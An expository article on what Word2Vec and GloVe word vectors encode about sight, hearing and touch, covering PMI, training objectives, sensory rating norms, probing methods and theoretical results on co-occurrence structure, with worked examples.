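# What Word2Vec and GloVe vectors encode about sight, hearing and touch, and how far word co-occurrence can go

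## Word vectors, and how people's knowledge of the senses is measured

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word in a computer program. The two best-known methods for making word vectors are Word2Vec, which researchers at Google published in 2013, and GloVe, which a Stanford group published in 2014. Both compute a word's vector only from the words that appear near it in billions of words of news, encyclopedia articles or web pages.

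Word vectors can look as if they came from experience. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) shows a set of Word2Vec vectors in which the words closest to *sweet* include *honey*, *candy*, *juice* and *chocolate*, although the vectors were learned only from text. Psychologists, linguists and AI researchers have used such vectors to ask how much of what people know about how things look, sound and feel can be found in word patterns alone. Answering this requires knowing exactly how the vectors are computed from text, and comparing them with a record of what people know.

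### The distributional idea

Both methods rest on an idea from the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Linguists can therefore infer meaning from context, an approach called *distributional semantics*. The American linguist Zellig Harris pointed out that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* share nearly all their contexts while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some, and proposed that differences in meaning go along with differences in distribution. The British linguist J. R. Firth summarized the idea as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

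Textbooks tend to cite Harris and Firth together. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, went back to the originals and found two quite different theories. Harris wanted a linguistics that was complete without anything from outside language. Firth always began with the "context of situation", which included the objects and people present as well as the words. Word2Vec and GloVe follow Harris here, since they use only the surrounding words as context. They leave out the thunderclap that made somebody say *thunder*, which Firth would have included.

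*The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of co-occurrence, using the phrases *green paint*, *blue dye* and *red colour*. *Green* and *paint* appear together, which is first-order co-occurrence. *Green*, *blue* and *red* may never appear in the same sentence, but they appear beside similar words, which is second-order co-occurrence. Words related in this second way often have similar meanings, but they can also be opposites, such as *loud* and *quiet*, which fit the same sentences. Sahlgren concedes that simple distributional models cannot tell synonyms from antonyms, which makes it harder to read sensory properties off word vectors.

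### Counting neighbours

The simplest word vector is a row of counts. Choose a window, say four words to the left and four to the right. Go through a body of text (a *corpus*), and each time a word appears, add one to its tally for every word inside the window. The finished table has a row and a column for each word in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin print a corner of one that comes from Wikipedia:

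| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

*Cherry* and *strawberry* resemble each other here because both keep company with *pie* and *sugar*. The usual measure of such resemblance is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two rows:

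$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}}$$

Here $v_i$ and $w_i$ are the numbers in column $i$ of the two rows, and $N$ is the number of columns. The numerator, the *dot product*, grows when both rows have large numbers in the same columns. Dividing by the lengths of the two rows keeps common words from scoring higher just because their counts are larger. Rows that point the same way score 1, and rows with no nonzero columns in common score 0. Using only the columns for *pie*, *data* and *computer*, Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

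Raw counts have another weakness, which is that very common words sit next to nearly everything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance. In the form that Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives in a set of lecture slides, it is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

where $P(w,c)$ is the share of all word-and-neighbour pairs that consist of $w$ and $c$, and $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ are the shares that involve each word at all. A PMI of 0 means that the words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and a PMI of 3 means eight times as often. Suppose the twenty cells above were the whole corpus. *Information* meets *data* nine times as often as *cherry* meets *pie*, yet the PMI of the first pair is only about 0.1, because both words are everywhere in this little table. The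 PMI of *cherry* and *pie* is about 4.4, or 21 times the chance rate.

Negative PMI values are hard to trust. Two words that each make up a millionth of a text should appear together by chance once in a trillion word pairs, and hardly any corpus is big enough to show that they do so less often. Many researchers therefore replace negative values with zero, which gives *positive PMI*.

### Word2Vec and GloVe

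A full co-occurrence table has tens of thousands of columns, and most of its cells are zero. Word2Vec and GloVe compress the same kind of information into 50 to 1,000 numbers per word. These numbers no longer correspond to particular neighbouring words, and a single number has no clear meaning on its own.

Word2Vec does this without ever writing the table out. In its *skip-gram* version, every word starts with a random vector, and training then runs through the text, adjusting the vectors so that each word becomes a better predictor of the words around it. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, set out to make this quantity as large as possible:

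$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{u\in C_t}\log p(u\mid w_t)$$

$T$ is the number of words in the training text, $w_t$ is the word at position $t$, and $C_t$ is the set of its neighbours, the words inside the window around it, so $u$ stands for each neighbour in turn. The probability comes from dot products:

$$p(w_O\mid w_I)=\frac{\exp\left(v'_{w_O}\cdot v_{w_I}\right)}{\sum_{w=1}^{W}\exp\left(v'_{w}\cdot v_{w_I}\right)}$$

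Each word $w$ has two vectors, $v_w$ for when it is the word in the middle and $v'_w$ for when it is a neighbour. $w_I$ is the middle word, $w_O$ the neighbour, and $W$ the size of the vocabulary. The bottom line adds up a term for every word in the language, perhaps millions of them, at each step of training. To avoid that expense, Mikolov and colleagues replaced each $\log p$ with a cheaper test, *negative sampling*:

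$$\log\sigma\left(v'_{w_O}\cdot v_{w_I}\right)+\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log\sigma\left(-v'_{n_m}\cdot v_{w_I}\right)$$

The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, the first term raises the dot product between two words that appeared together. The sum lowers the dot products between the middle word and $k$ noise words, $n_1$ to $n_k$, which the program draws at random with probability proportional to word frequency raised to the power 3/4. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the phrase *apricot jam* pulls the vectors for those two words together and pushes *apricot* away from random words such as *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. Training moves the vectors of words with the same neighbours in the same directions, so they end up close together even if the words never appear together. The resulting vectors are closely related mathematically to a table of PMI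 values.

GloVe does build the table, and then fits vectors to it. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while *gas* is about 12 times as likely to appear near *steam*. *Water*, which goes with both, has a ratio of 1.36, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, 0.96. Ratios of this sort pick out a physical difference between two substances from nothing but counts. Since a ratio becomes a difference once one takes logarithms, Pennington and colleagues wanted vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts, and they minimise

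$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ appears near word $i$, with distant neighbours counting for less. The vector of word $i$ is $w_i$, the vector of word $j$ as a neighbour is $\tilde w_j$, and $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are single numbers that account for how common each word is. The part in brackets is the difference between the model's prediction and the log of the count. The weight $f(X_{ij})$ equals $(X_{ij}/100)^{3/4}$ for counts under 100 and 1 otherwise, so rare and noisy pairs matter less. Pairs that never occur near each other, which make up 75 to 95 per cent of the table, have a weight of zero and drop out.

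Reviews such as Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, sort these methods into "count" models and "prediction" models. The division matters little here. Pennington and colleagues argue that the two kinds are not very different fundamentally, because both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics.

The size of the window matters more. A narrow window favours words for the same kind of thing, while a wide one favours words on the same topic. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a skip-gram window of two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter novels, are other fictional schools. With five words on each side, the nearest neighbours are *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*, two characters in the novels.

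### One vector per word

Vectors of this sort are *static*, meaning a word has the same vector in every sentence, so *mouse* has one vector for both the rodent and the computer device. fastText, a later relative of Word2Vec, is also static, but it builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for fragments of its spelling (*whe*, *her* and *ere* for *where*), so it can produce a vector even for a word missing from its training text. Language models such as BERT produce a new vector for a word each time it appears.

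Most research has moved on to newer models that produce contextual or sentence-level vectors. In *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026) reviewed 149 papers that introduce embedding methods and found that the odds of a paper concerning such vectors were 6.4 times higher after the release of GPT-3 in 2020 than before. Static vectors are still better for studying what co-occurrence alone can encode, because researchers can specify exactly what went into them.

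Few researchers train their own. They download ready-made vectors, and the same few files turn up in study after study. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, used three of them:

| Vectors | Training text | Length of text | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Google News articles | 100 billion words | 3 million |
| GloVe | Wikipedia (2014) and Gigaword 5, a news archive | 6 billion words | 400,000 |
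| GloVe | Common Crawl, a collection of web pages | 840 billion words | 2.2 million |

According to Pennington and colleagues, the downloadable Word2Vec file was trained with *continuous bag-of-words*, although many papers, including Lucy and Gauthier's, say it was trained with skip-gram. Continuous bag-of-words predicts a word from its neighbours, while skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. The downloadable Word2Vec and GloVe files differ in algorithm, type of text and amount of text all at once, so when one does better on a test of sensory knowledge, it is seldom clear why.

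### What people say about things

To compare word vectors with people's knowledge of the senses, researchers use surveys that ask people either to list the properties of a thing or to rate a word on scales.

Lists of properties are called *feature norms*. The most widely used are those of the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues, who asked 725 people to write down features of 541 concrete things. About thirty people described each thing, according to *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, which compares such datasets. McRae's team kept a feature if at least five of them named it. That left 2,526 features, which the team sorted into types including colour, visual form, sound, touch, taste, function and *taxonomic* features, which give the category a thing belongs to. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property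 norms*, by Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), followed much the same procedure with 638 concepts and 123 participants. It kept any feature that at least two people named, which left 2,725.

These lists record only what came to mind, so they leave out some of what people know. For example, few people would think to write that a cherry is smaller than a piano, though they know it is. A missing feature may therefore be true of a concept, and a test that counts it as false will penalize vectors that correctly encode it. The data are also sparse. By Lucy and Gauthier's figures, the average feature belongs to about three concepts in the McRae norms and about four in the CSLB norms.

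Rating scales avoid the problem of omission by asking everyone the same question. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (2019), Lynott, Connell and colleagues had 3,500 people rate 39,707 English words and short phrases. They scored from 0 to 5 how much they experience what each one refers to through each of six senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell, and *interoception*, or sensation inside the body. Separately, people rated how much they experience it through action with the mouth and throat, the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the rest of the head, and the torso. About 18 people rated each word for the senses, and they agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency among raters with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.90 for sight to 0.96 for taste.

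Sight is the strongest sense for 74 per cent of the words, against 11 per cent for hearing and 9 per cent for interoception. Touch leads for only 975 words and smell for 216. A program that answered "sight" every time would be right for about three words in four, so vectors must do better than that to support a claim that they identify a word's main sense. The ratings also don't show whether a word refers to something with specific sensory qualities. Lynott and colleagues give *thunder* and *mockery* as examples of words that hearing dominates, but mockery has no particular volume or pitch.

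Like static vectors, the norms have a single entry for each word, even if it has several meanings. The later paper *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports ratings for ambiguous words in sentences.

The neurologist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues collected a smaller but more detailed set of ratings. People rated 535 words on 65 attributes of experience, which the team chose with the brain's systems in mind. According to *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, the words are 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives, and the attributes fall into 14 domains. *Demonstrative Reference and Semantic Space* lists the attributes, including seven related to sound (Audition, Loud, Low, High, Sound, Music and Speech) and, for touch and bodily feeling, Touch, Temperature, Texture, Weight and Pain. *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level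 Meanings From Word-Level Features* describes how Binder's team collected ratings for an earlier batch of 242 words. About thirty people rated each word from 0 to 6, answering questions such as how far they think of a chair as having a fixed location. The Lancaster norms cover about seventy times as many words but have no scale for loudness.

### Probes and scores

To test whether a vector contains this human knowledge, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a human-supplied label from the vector. Lucy and Gauthier trained one for each feature, such as *is juicy* or *is high pitched*. Each probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the thing the word names has the feature. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit the human labels.

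With 300 numbers per word and only a handful of juicy things to learn from, a probe can easily fit its examples by chance. A *held-out test* guards against this by having the probe predict labels for words it was not trained on. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, matched 34,110 entries from the Lancaster norms to Word2Vec and GloVe vectors, trained on 70 per cent of them, tuned the settings on 15 per cent and tested on the remaining 15. On ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a small neural network had an average squared error of 0.016 with Word2Vec and 0.017 with GloVe, compared with 0.028 for guessing the average rating for every word.

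*R²* is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0 or below. Gupta and colleagues' errors work out to an *R²* of roughly 0.4 across all eleven scales together, which is clearly better than guessing the average but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

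A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rankings. Correlation is more forgiving than R², because a probe that gave exactly half the right rating for every word would have a perfect correlation but a poor R². Correlations can also make a probe seem more accurate than it is, since a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an R² of only 0.36, even after the best straight-line correction.

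Yes-or-no features need a different score. If five things out of 597 have a feature, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 99 per cent of the time. Lucy and Gauthier therefore used *F1*, which gives such a probe a score of zero. F1 combines the share of a probe's "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it detects.

### Four claims about thunder

The claim that word vectors encode sensory knowledge can mean at least four things, some stronger than others. People often cite results that support one of them as evidence for another.

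*Sense association* means linking a word to a sense, such as *thunder* to hearing. A vector could encode this link merely by being close to the vectors of words for other things people hear. The Lancaster ratings are the natural test for it.

An example of a *property* claim is that thunder is loud. A whisper has as much to do with hearing as a thunderclap does, so a probe that predicts hearing ratings perfectly may not predict loudness at all. Feature norms test property claims, though a probe can get many of them right by identifying a word's category and assigning the properties typical of that category.

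An *ordering* claim is one such as "thunder is louder than rain". Yes-or-no labels cannot settle it, since people may well call both loud. Testing it requires graded judgements, such as those on Binder's scale for Loud, and vectors that preserve differences of degree.

*Recognition* is the claim that a particular sound, heard now, is thunder. A survey about words cannot test it, because passing requires hearing a rumble and naming it correctly. A static vector takes in no sound, so it cannot pass on its own, however well it does on the other three. It might still help a system that has a microphone. Philosophers and AI researchers still dispute whether a word has its full meaning without such a link to things and experiences, called its *grounding*.

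## How the structure of perception can show up in word counts

Word2Vec and GloVe are trained only on text, so anything their vectors encode about sound must come from that text. Text contains information about sound because the people who write it can hear. They are more likely to write *loud* or *deafening* when describing a thunderclap than when describing a whisper. Over billions of words, such choices give *thunder* and *whisper* different neighbours. A word's vector is a compressed record of its neighbours, so the vectors can preserve some of the difference between the two sounds.

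A difference that people hear shows up in word vectors only if it changes which words they put near each other and the change is large enough to survive the compression into vectors. Researchers now have a fairly complete mathematical description of the compression, and a toy example makes it easier to follow.

### A small table of counts

Suppose that an imaginary corpus contains these counts of how often four nouns fall near four other words:

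| | loud | deafening | hush | soft | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thunder | 24 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| siren | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| whisper | 4 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| library | 8 | 0 | 18 | 14 | 40 |
| total | 64 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 160 |

*Library* appears near *loud* a few times because people complain about loud visitors. Suppose also that *whisper* and *library* never appear near each other in the corpus.

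*Thunder* meets *deafening* 12 times. By chance they would meet 40 × 24 / 160 = 6 times, so the pair occurs twice as often as chance predicts:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{thunder},\text{deafening})=\log_2\frac{12\times160}{40\times24}=\log_2 2=1$$

*Whisper* meets *loud* 4 times where chance predicts 16:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{whisper},\text{loud})=\log_2\frac{4\times160}{40\times64}=\log_2\tfrac14=-2$$

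Doing the same for every cell, and replacing negative values with zero, gives the positive PMI table:

| | loud | deafening | hush | soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thunder | 0.585 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| siren | 0.807 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| whisper | 0 | 0 | 0.585 | 1.263 |
| library | 0 | 0 | 1.170 | 0.485 |

The cosine similarity of *whisper* and *library* is then

$$\frac{0.585\times1.170+1.263\times0.485}{1.392\times1.267}\approx0.74$$

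*Whisper* and *thunder* have a cosine of 0 because no column is above zero for both. *Whisper* and *library* never occur together, but their vectors are similar only because both words occur with *hush* and *soft*. This is called second-order co-occurrence.

Such a number is easy to overinterpret. "Library" and "whisper" are similar in this example because people associate both with quiet, but that doesn't mean a library, which has no sound of its own, sounds like a whisper. Real counts would also separate the two pairs of nouns less cleanly, because opposites share so many neighbouring words.

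If *siren* never appears near *hush* in a corpus, their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Positive PMI replaces this and all other negative values with 0, the same value it gives to two words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, partially defend this by noting that people easily think of words that go with *Canada*, such as *snow*, but find it much harder to think of words that don't, such as *desert*. *Why So Down?* (2019) responds that it is unclear what information the replacement loses. The loss could matter for sensory knowledge, since the rarity of *deafening* near *whisper* is evidence about whispers.

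### What skip-gram aims for

Word2Vec's skip-gram method never builds a table, but Levy and Goldberg showed that it is heading for one. Take a word $w$ and a neighbour $c$, and let $x$ be the dot product of their vectors. In the whole corpus, $w$ and $c$ appear together $\#(w,c)$ times. The random noise words produce the same pair about $k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times, where $k$ is the number of noise words for each real one, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ are the number of pairs that involve each word, and $|D|$ is the number of pairs in total. The part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

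$$\ell(x)=\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

The first term pushes $x$ up and the second pushes it down. They balance where the derivative is zero, and since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, that happens when

$$e^x=\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

With natural logarithms and five noise words, the target for *thunder* and *deafening* is 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92. Subtracting $\log k$ lowers every pair by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking of pairs. Levy and Goldberg made the simplifying assumption that noise words are drawn in direct proportion to their frequency, which alters only the term for how common $c$ is.

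GloVe has a similar target. If the extra number it fits for each word ends up near the logarithm of the word's frequency, the dot product is approximately PMI plus a constant. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) accordingly treats GloVe, skip-gram and direct compression of a PMI table as methods related to the same table.

Both methods would store the PMI table exactly if their vectors had enough room, but they do not. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, and a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a table that wide. Training leaves larger errors on rare pairs because frequent pairs contribute more to the objective. With five noise words, skip-gram ended 36 per cent away from the best possible value of its objective when it had 500 numbers per word, and 7 per cent away when it had 1,000. We therefore cannot tell from the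 PMI table alone which parts of it real vectors keep.

### Which patterns survive compression

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered that for a close relative of Word2Vec. They replaced its objective with a simpler approximation, gave each word one vector in place of two, and weighted the word pairs so that every cell of the table counts equally. With those changes they could solve the training exactly. The vectors end up approximating this table:

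$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

$P_{ij}$, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the same shares of word pairs that PMI uses. The numerator is how far the pair departs from chance, and the denominator is the average of the actual and chance rates. For pairs not too far from chance, $M^\star$ is nearly the same as PMI. *Thunder* and *deafening*, at twice the chance rate, get 0.67 where natural-log PMI gives 0.69. The two differ at the extremes because $M^\star$ stays between −2 and 2. Words that never occur together get −2 instead of minus infinity, so missing pairs still count as evidence. On the small table above, $M^\star$ changes the cosine of *whisper* and *thunder* from 0 to −0.69, and that of *whisper* and *library* from 0.74 to 0.95.

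The compression keeps the *leading eigenvectors* of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. One can think of it as a pattern running through the counts, with an *eigenvalue* that measures the pattern's strength. A vector with $d$ numbers keeps the $d$ strongest patterns:

$$W_{i\mu}=\Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{\lambda_\mu},\qquad \mu=1,\dots,d$$

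Here $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is the value of word $i$ in pattern $\mu$, and $\lambda_\mu$ is that pattern's eigenvalue. In the small example, the rectangular version of this calculation (a *singular value decomposition*) finds one dominant pattern. It gives *thunder* 0.42, *siren* 0.60, *whisper* −0.51 and *library* −0.45, and accounts for about 80 per cent of the sum of the squared cells. A single number per word would therefore separate the noisy nouns from the quiet ones. It would also put *siren* ahead of *thunder*, but only because *thunder* happened to occur with *hush* and *soft* four times.

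Training learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first, and the time a pattern takes is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. When Karkada and colleagues trained their version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, each of the top patterns matched a recognisable topic, and the resulting vectors were very similar to Word2Vec's in what they had learned and in their test scores. The exact solution holds only for certain ways of weighting the word pairs, so it only approximates the downloadable vectors, though apparently well. Training depends only on the dot products between vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors are rotated together, so a single number in a word vector has no clear meaning.

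How strong a pattern is depends on how much the corresponding attribute affects word choice. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, worked this out for yes-or-no attributes, starting from psychological research that describes words by lists of features. In the simplest version of their model, each word has a value of +1 or −1 for each attribute, such as royal or not royal. Words that agree on attribute $k$ meet $1+s_k$ times as often as they otherwise would, and words that disagree meet $1-s_k$ times as often. Each attribute then has its own pattern, with an eigenvalue proportional to

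$$\beta_k=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

If loudness were such an attribute and had $s=0.5$, $\beta$ would be 0.55. With $s=0.05$, $\beta$ would be 0.05, eleven times weaker, and many other patterns would be stronger. With $s=0$, it would be zero. Korchinski and colleagues compared their model with Wikipedia counts and with analogies like *king* is to *man* as *queen* is to *woman*, none of which concern the senses. The formula applies to a sensory attribute only to the extent that the attribute shifts co-occurrence in the same independent way.

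### The circle of months

The best evidence that such counts can reflect the structure of something outside language comes from the months of the year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that, for words that correspond to points along a hidden scale, how often two of them appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. This is roughly true for months. January and February appear together about as often as November and December, and both pairs appear together more often than January and July.

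Written as a table, this means that each month's row is the previous month's row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any table like that are waves. The strongest pair of waves rises and falls once over the year, with one wave three months behind the other, so the first two numbers in the vector of month $m$ are

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\qquad \sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}$$

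up to a constant. Plotted on paper, these are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. Weaker waves that go up and down twice a year or more bend the circle into a saddle, which researchers in this area compare to a Pringle.

Karkada and colleagues computed their vectors from a table built on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months formed the circle, but they had to leave out May when finding its plane, because a static vector for *may* mixes the month with the verb. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, got the same shape from only 17 million words. They kept only the 3,129 of 19,115 occurrences of *may* that looked like the month. That raised the average cosine between each month's predicted and actual position from 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the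 month names were shuffled. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart.

Word vectors can place the months in a circle, in the right order, without evidence from phrases like "between March and April". Karkada and colleagues overwrote every month-to-month cell in the co-occurrence table with the value that chance predicts, and the vectors, with 1,000 numbers each, still formed the circle. The order came from the months' counts with other words. *Ski* appears more with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* and *hurricane* do the reverse, so winter months resemble one another in the same way that *whisper* resembles *library*. In a smaller test with no month-to-month counts, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order. When the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, replaced the seasonal words, the order was lost.

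The same paper offers a model of why this happens, and it is the clearest formal version of the idea that writers' experience shapes their word counts. Let $t$ be the time of year that a piece of text is about. Each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ when it is most common:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

The function $g$ describes how much more common a word becomes near its own season and how much rarer away from it. Averaging over the year gives

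$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\bigl(1+K(t_i-t_j)\bigr),\qquad K(\Delta)=\frac1T\int g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du$$

where $T$ is the length of the year. *Ski* and *December* have nothing to do with each other in this model except that both follow the season. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while removing the month-to-month counts changes only 144 cells. In a large vocabulary the damage is too small to matter.

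Something similar could hold for sound. A writer describing a noisy scene would use many words associated with noise, so those words would be related through the noise even if they rarely appeared together. Loudness runs along a line with two ends, unlike the months of the year, which form a loop. The theory predicts an open curve for lines, and Karkada and colleagues found one in the vectors for the years 1700 to 2020. A linear probe could recover the year from these vectors. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the same principles may explain the shapes that others have found inside language models for colour and temperature. Their own experiments covered time and place, and they did not test loudness or pitch.

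### Chords in Bach

Storan and colleagues come closer to hearing by studying music. They converted the scores of 371 chorales (hymn settings) by Johann Sebastian Bach into beat-by-beat sequences of chords. This gave 24,374 chords of 92 types. They analysed the 24 most common kinds in Western harmony, the twelve major and twelve minor triads, which made up 78 per cent of the total. They treated the chords as words and built the $M^\star$ table using a window of three chords on either side.

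Music theory suggests that moving a passage up or down by a fixed interval, called transposing, should not change which chords go together. C major should therefore appear with G major about as often, relative to chance, as D major appears with A major. A second possible symmetry is a mirror-image operation that swaps major and minor chords. To test both symmetries at once, Storan and colleagues replaced each cell of the table with the average of all the cells that the symmetries would make equal. These averages explained 82 per cent of the variation between cells ($R^2=0.822$), using 19 different values instead of 300. They also relabelled the chords at random 2,000 times, and no relabelling explained nearly as much of the variation.

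With that symmetry, the mathematics behind the circle of months produces two interlocking circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The strongest pattern in the Bach vectors was the *circle of fifths*, in which each step is seven semitones from the last, so that C sits next to G and F. The cosine between each chord's predicted and actual positions averaged 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. Storan and colleagues estimated the prediction from the same table that produced the vectors, so the 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. In a fairer test, they predicted the vectors of chorales they had held back. Averages that used the symmetry reached a cosine of 0.89 with just 12 chorales. Without the symmetry, it took about 50 chorales to do as well. Lahnala and colleagues had found the same circle in 2021 in vectors made from about 89,000 popular songs, so the result is not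 peculiar to Bach.

Bach chose the order of the chords by ear as well as by the conventions of his time, so the sequence carries traces of what sounded right to him and his listeners. But the program received only symbols, so nobody could work out from these vectors what C major sounds like. The conversion treats a chord as the same whichever octave its notes are in, and a score does not record *timbre*, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a trumpet.

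The vectors capture even pitch only partly. Their strongest pattern is the circle of fifths, which reflects which chords go together rather than the order of notes from low to high. C sits next to G on the circle, while C sharp, the next note up on a piano, is five steps away. So far as the circle is symmetric, rotating it by a step would fit the counts equally well, so the counts can't determine which point is C and which is D. Whether such relations could ever amount to knowing a sound is a philosophical question, separate from how well the vectors capture them.

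### When a sensory difference leaves no trace

The same equations also predict when word vectors will miss something that people can hear or see. The simplest case is a difference that does not affect the words people use. If one brand of kettle whistles a little higher than another but people write about both in the same way, then $g$ and $K$ are both zero, and the PMI between any two words is the same as if pitch did not exist, however much text there is.

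A perceptual difference that affects word choice only slightly can also be missing from the vectors, because each vector has a limited number of values and stronger patterns fill them first. Some of those stronger patterns come from categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by category, appear together in text more often than distant ones. They proved that, if this holds, the strongest patterns separate broad categories and the weaker ones separate finer categories. In their example, the second pattern separates animals from plants, the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and the difference between a daisy and a poppy comes later. The vectors may therefore encode these broader distinctions but leave out what distinguishes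 a poppy from a daisy, including its colour.

The night sky is a real example of the first kind of failure. Everyone can see which stars are near each other, and Storan and colleagues asked whether word counts contain that layout. For each text, they correlated $M^\star$ for pairs of stars and constellations with how close each pair is in the sky. In 17 million words of general Wikipedia text, the correlation was 0.01, no better than chance. Many of the names appeared with other meanings, such as *peacock* and *mimosa*, which are names of stars but usually refer to a bird and a plant.

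Only four of the 24 old astronomy books passed the test, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.45. Most of the four were observing guides, which lead the reader from one object to a nearby one. *Astronomy for Young Folks*, which goes through the year month by month and keeps returning to the same famous constellations, scored −0.08. The four books that passed contain about 131,000 words, less than a hundredth of the Wikipedia sample. They reflect the layout of the stars because their authors had a reason to mention neighbouring stars together, a reason other writers seldom have.

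People also tend to leave out what they take for granted (reporting bias), so even a difference that everyone notices may rarely appear in print.

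## Which sense a word belongs to

Sense association is the easiest of the four claims about word vectors to satisfy. Vectors satisfy it if they link *thunder* to hearing and *sour* to taste, which requires only that people use different words to write about sounds and food. Researchers have repeatedly found such links. They disagree about which senses the vectors capture best, and much of the disagreement comes from the scores they use.

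### Three groups of adjectives

Louwerse and Connell (2011), in *A Taste of Words*, studied 423 English adjectives for properties of objects, such as *sour* and *blaring*. In an earlier study, people had rated how strongly they experience each property through sight, touch, hearing, smell and taste. Louwerse and Connell counted how often each pair of adjectives appeared with at most three words between them, in phrases from a trillion words of text. They then applied *principal component analysis* to the logarithms of these counts to find the strongest patterns. Adjectives that appear near the same other adjectives score high on the same pattern, much as words with similar neighbors get similar word vectors.

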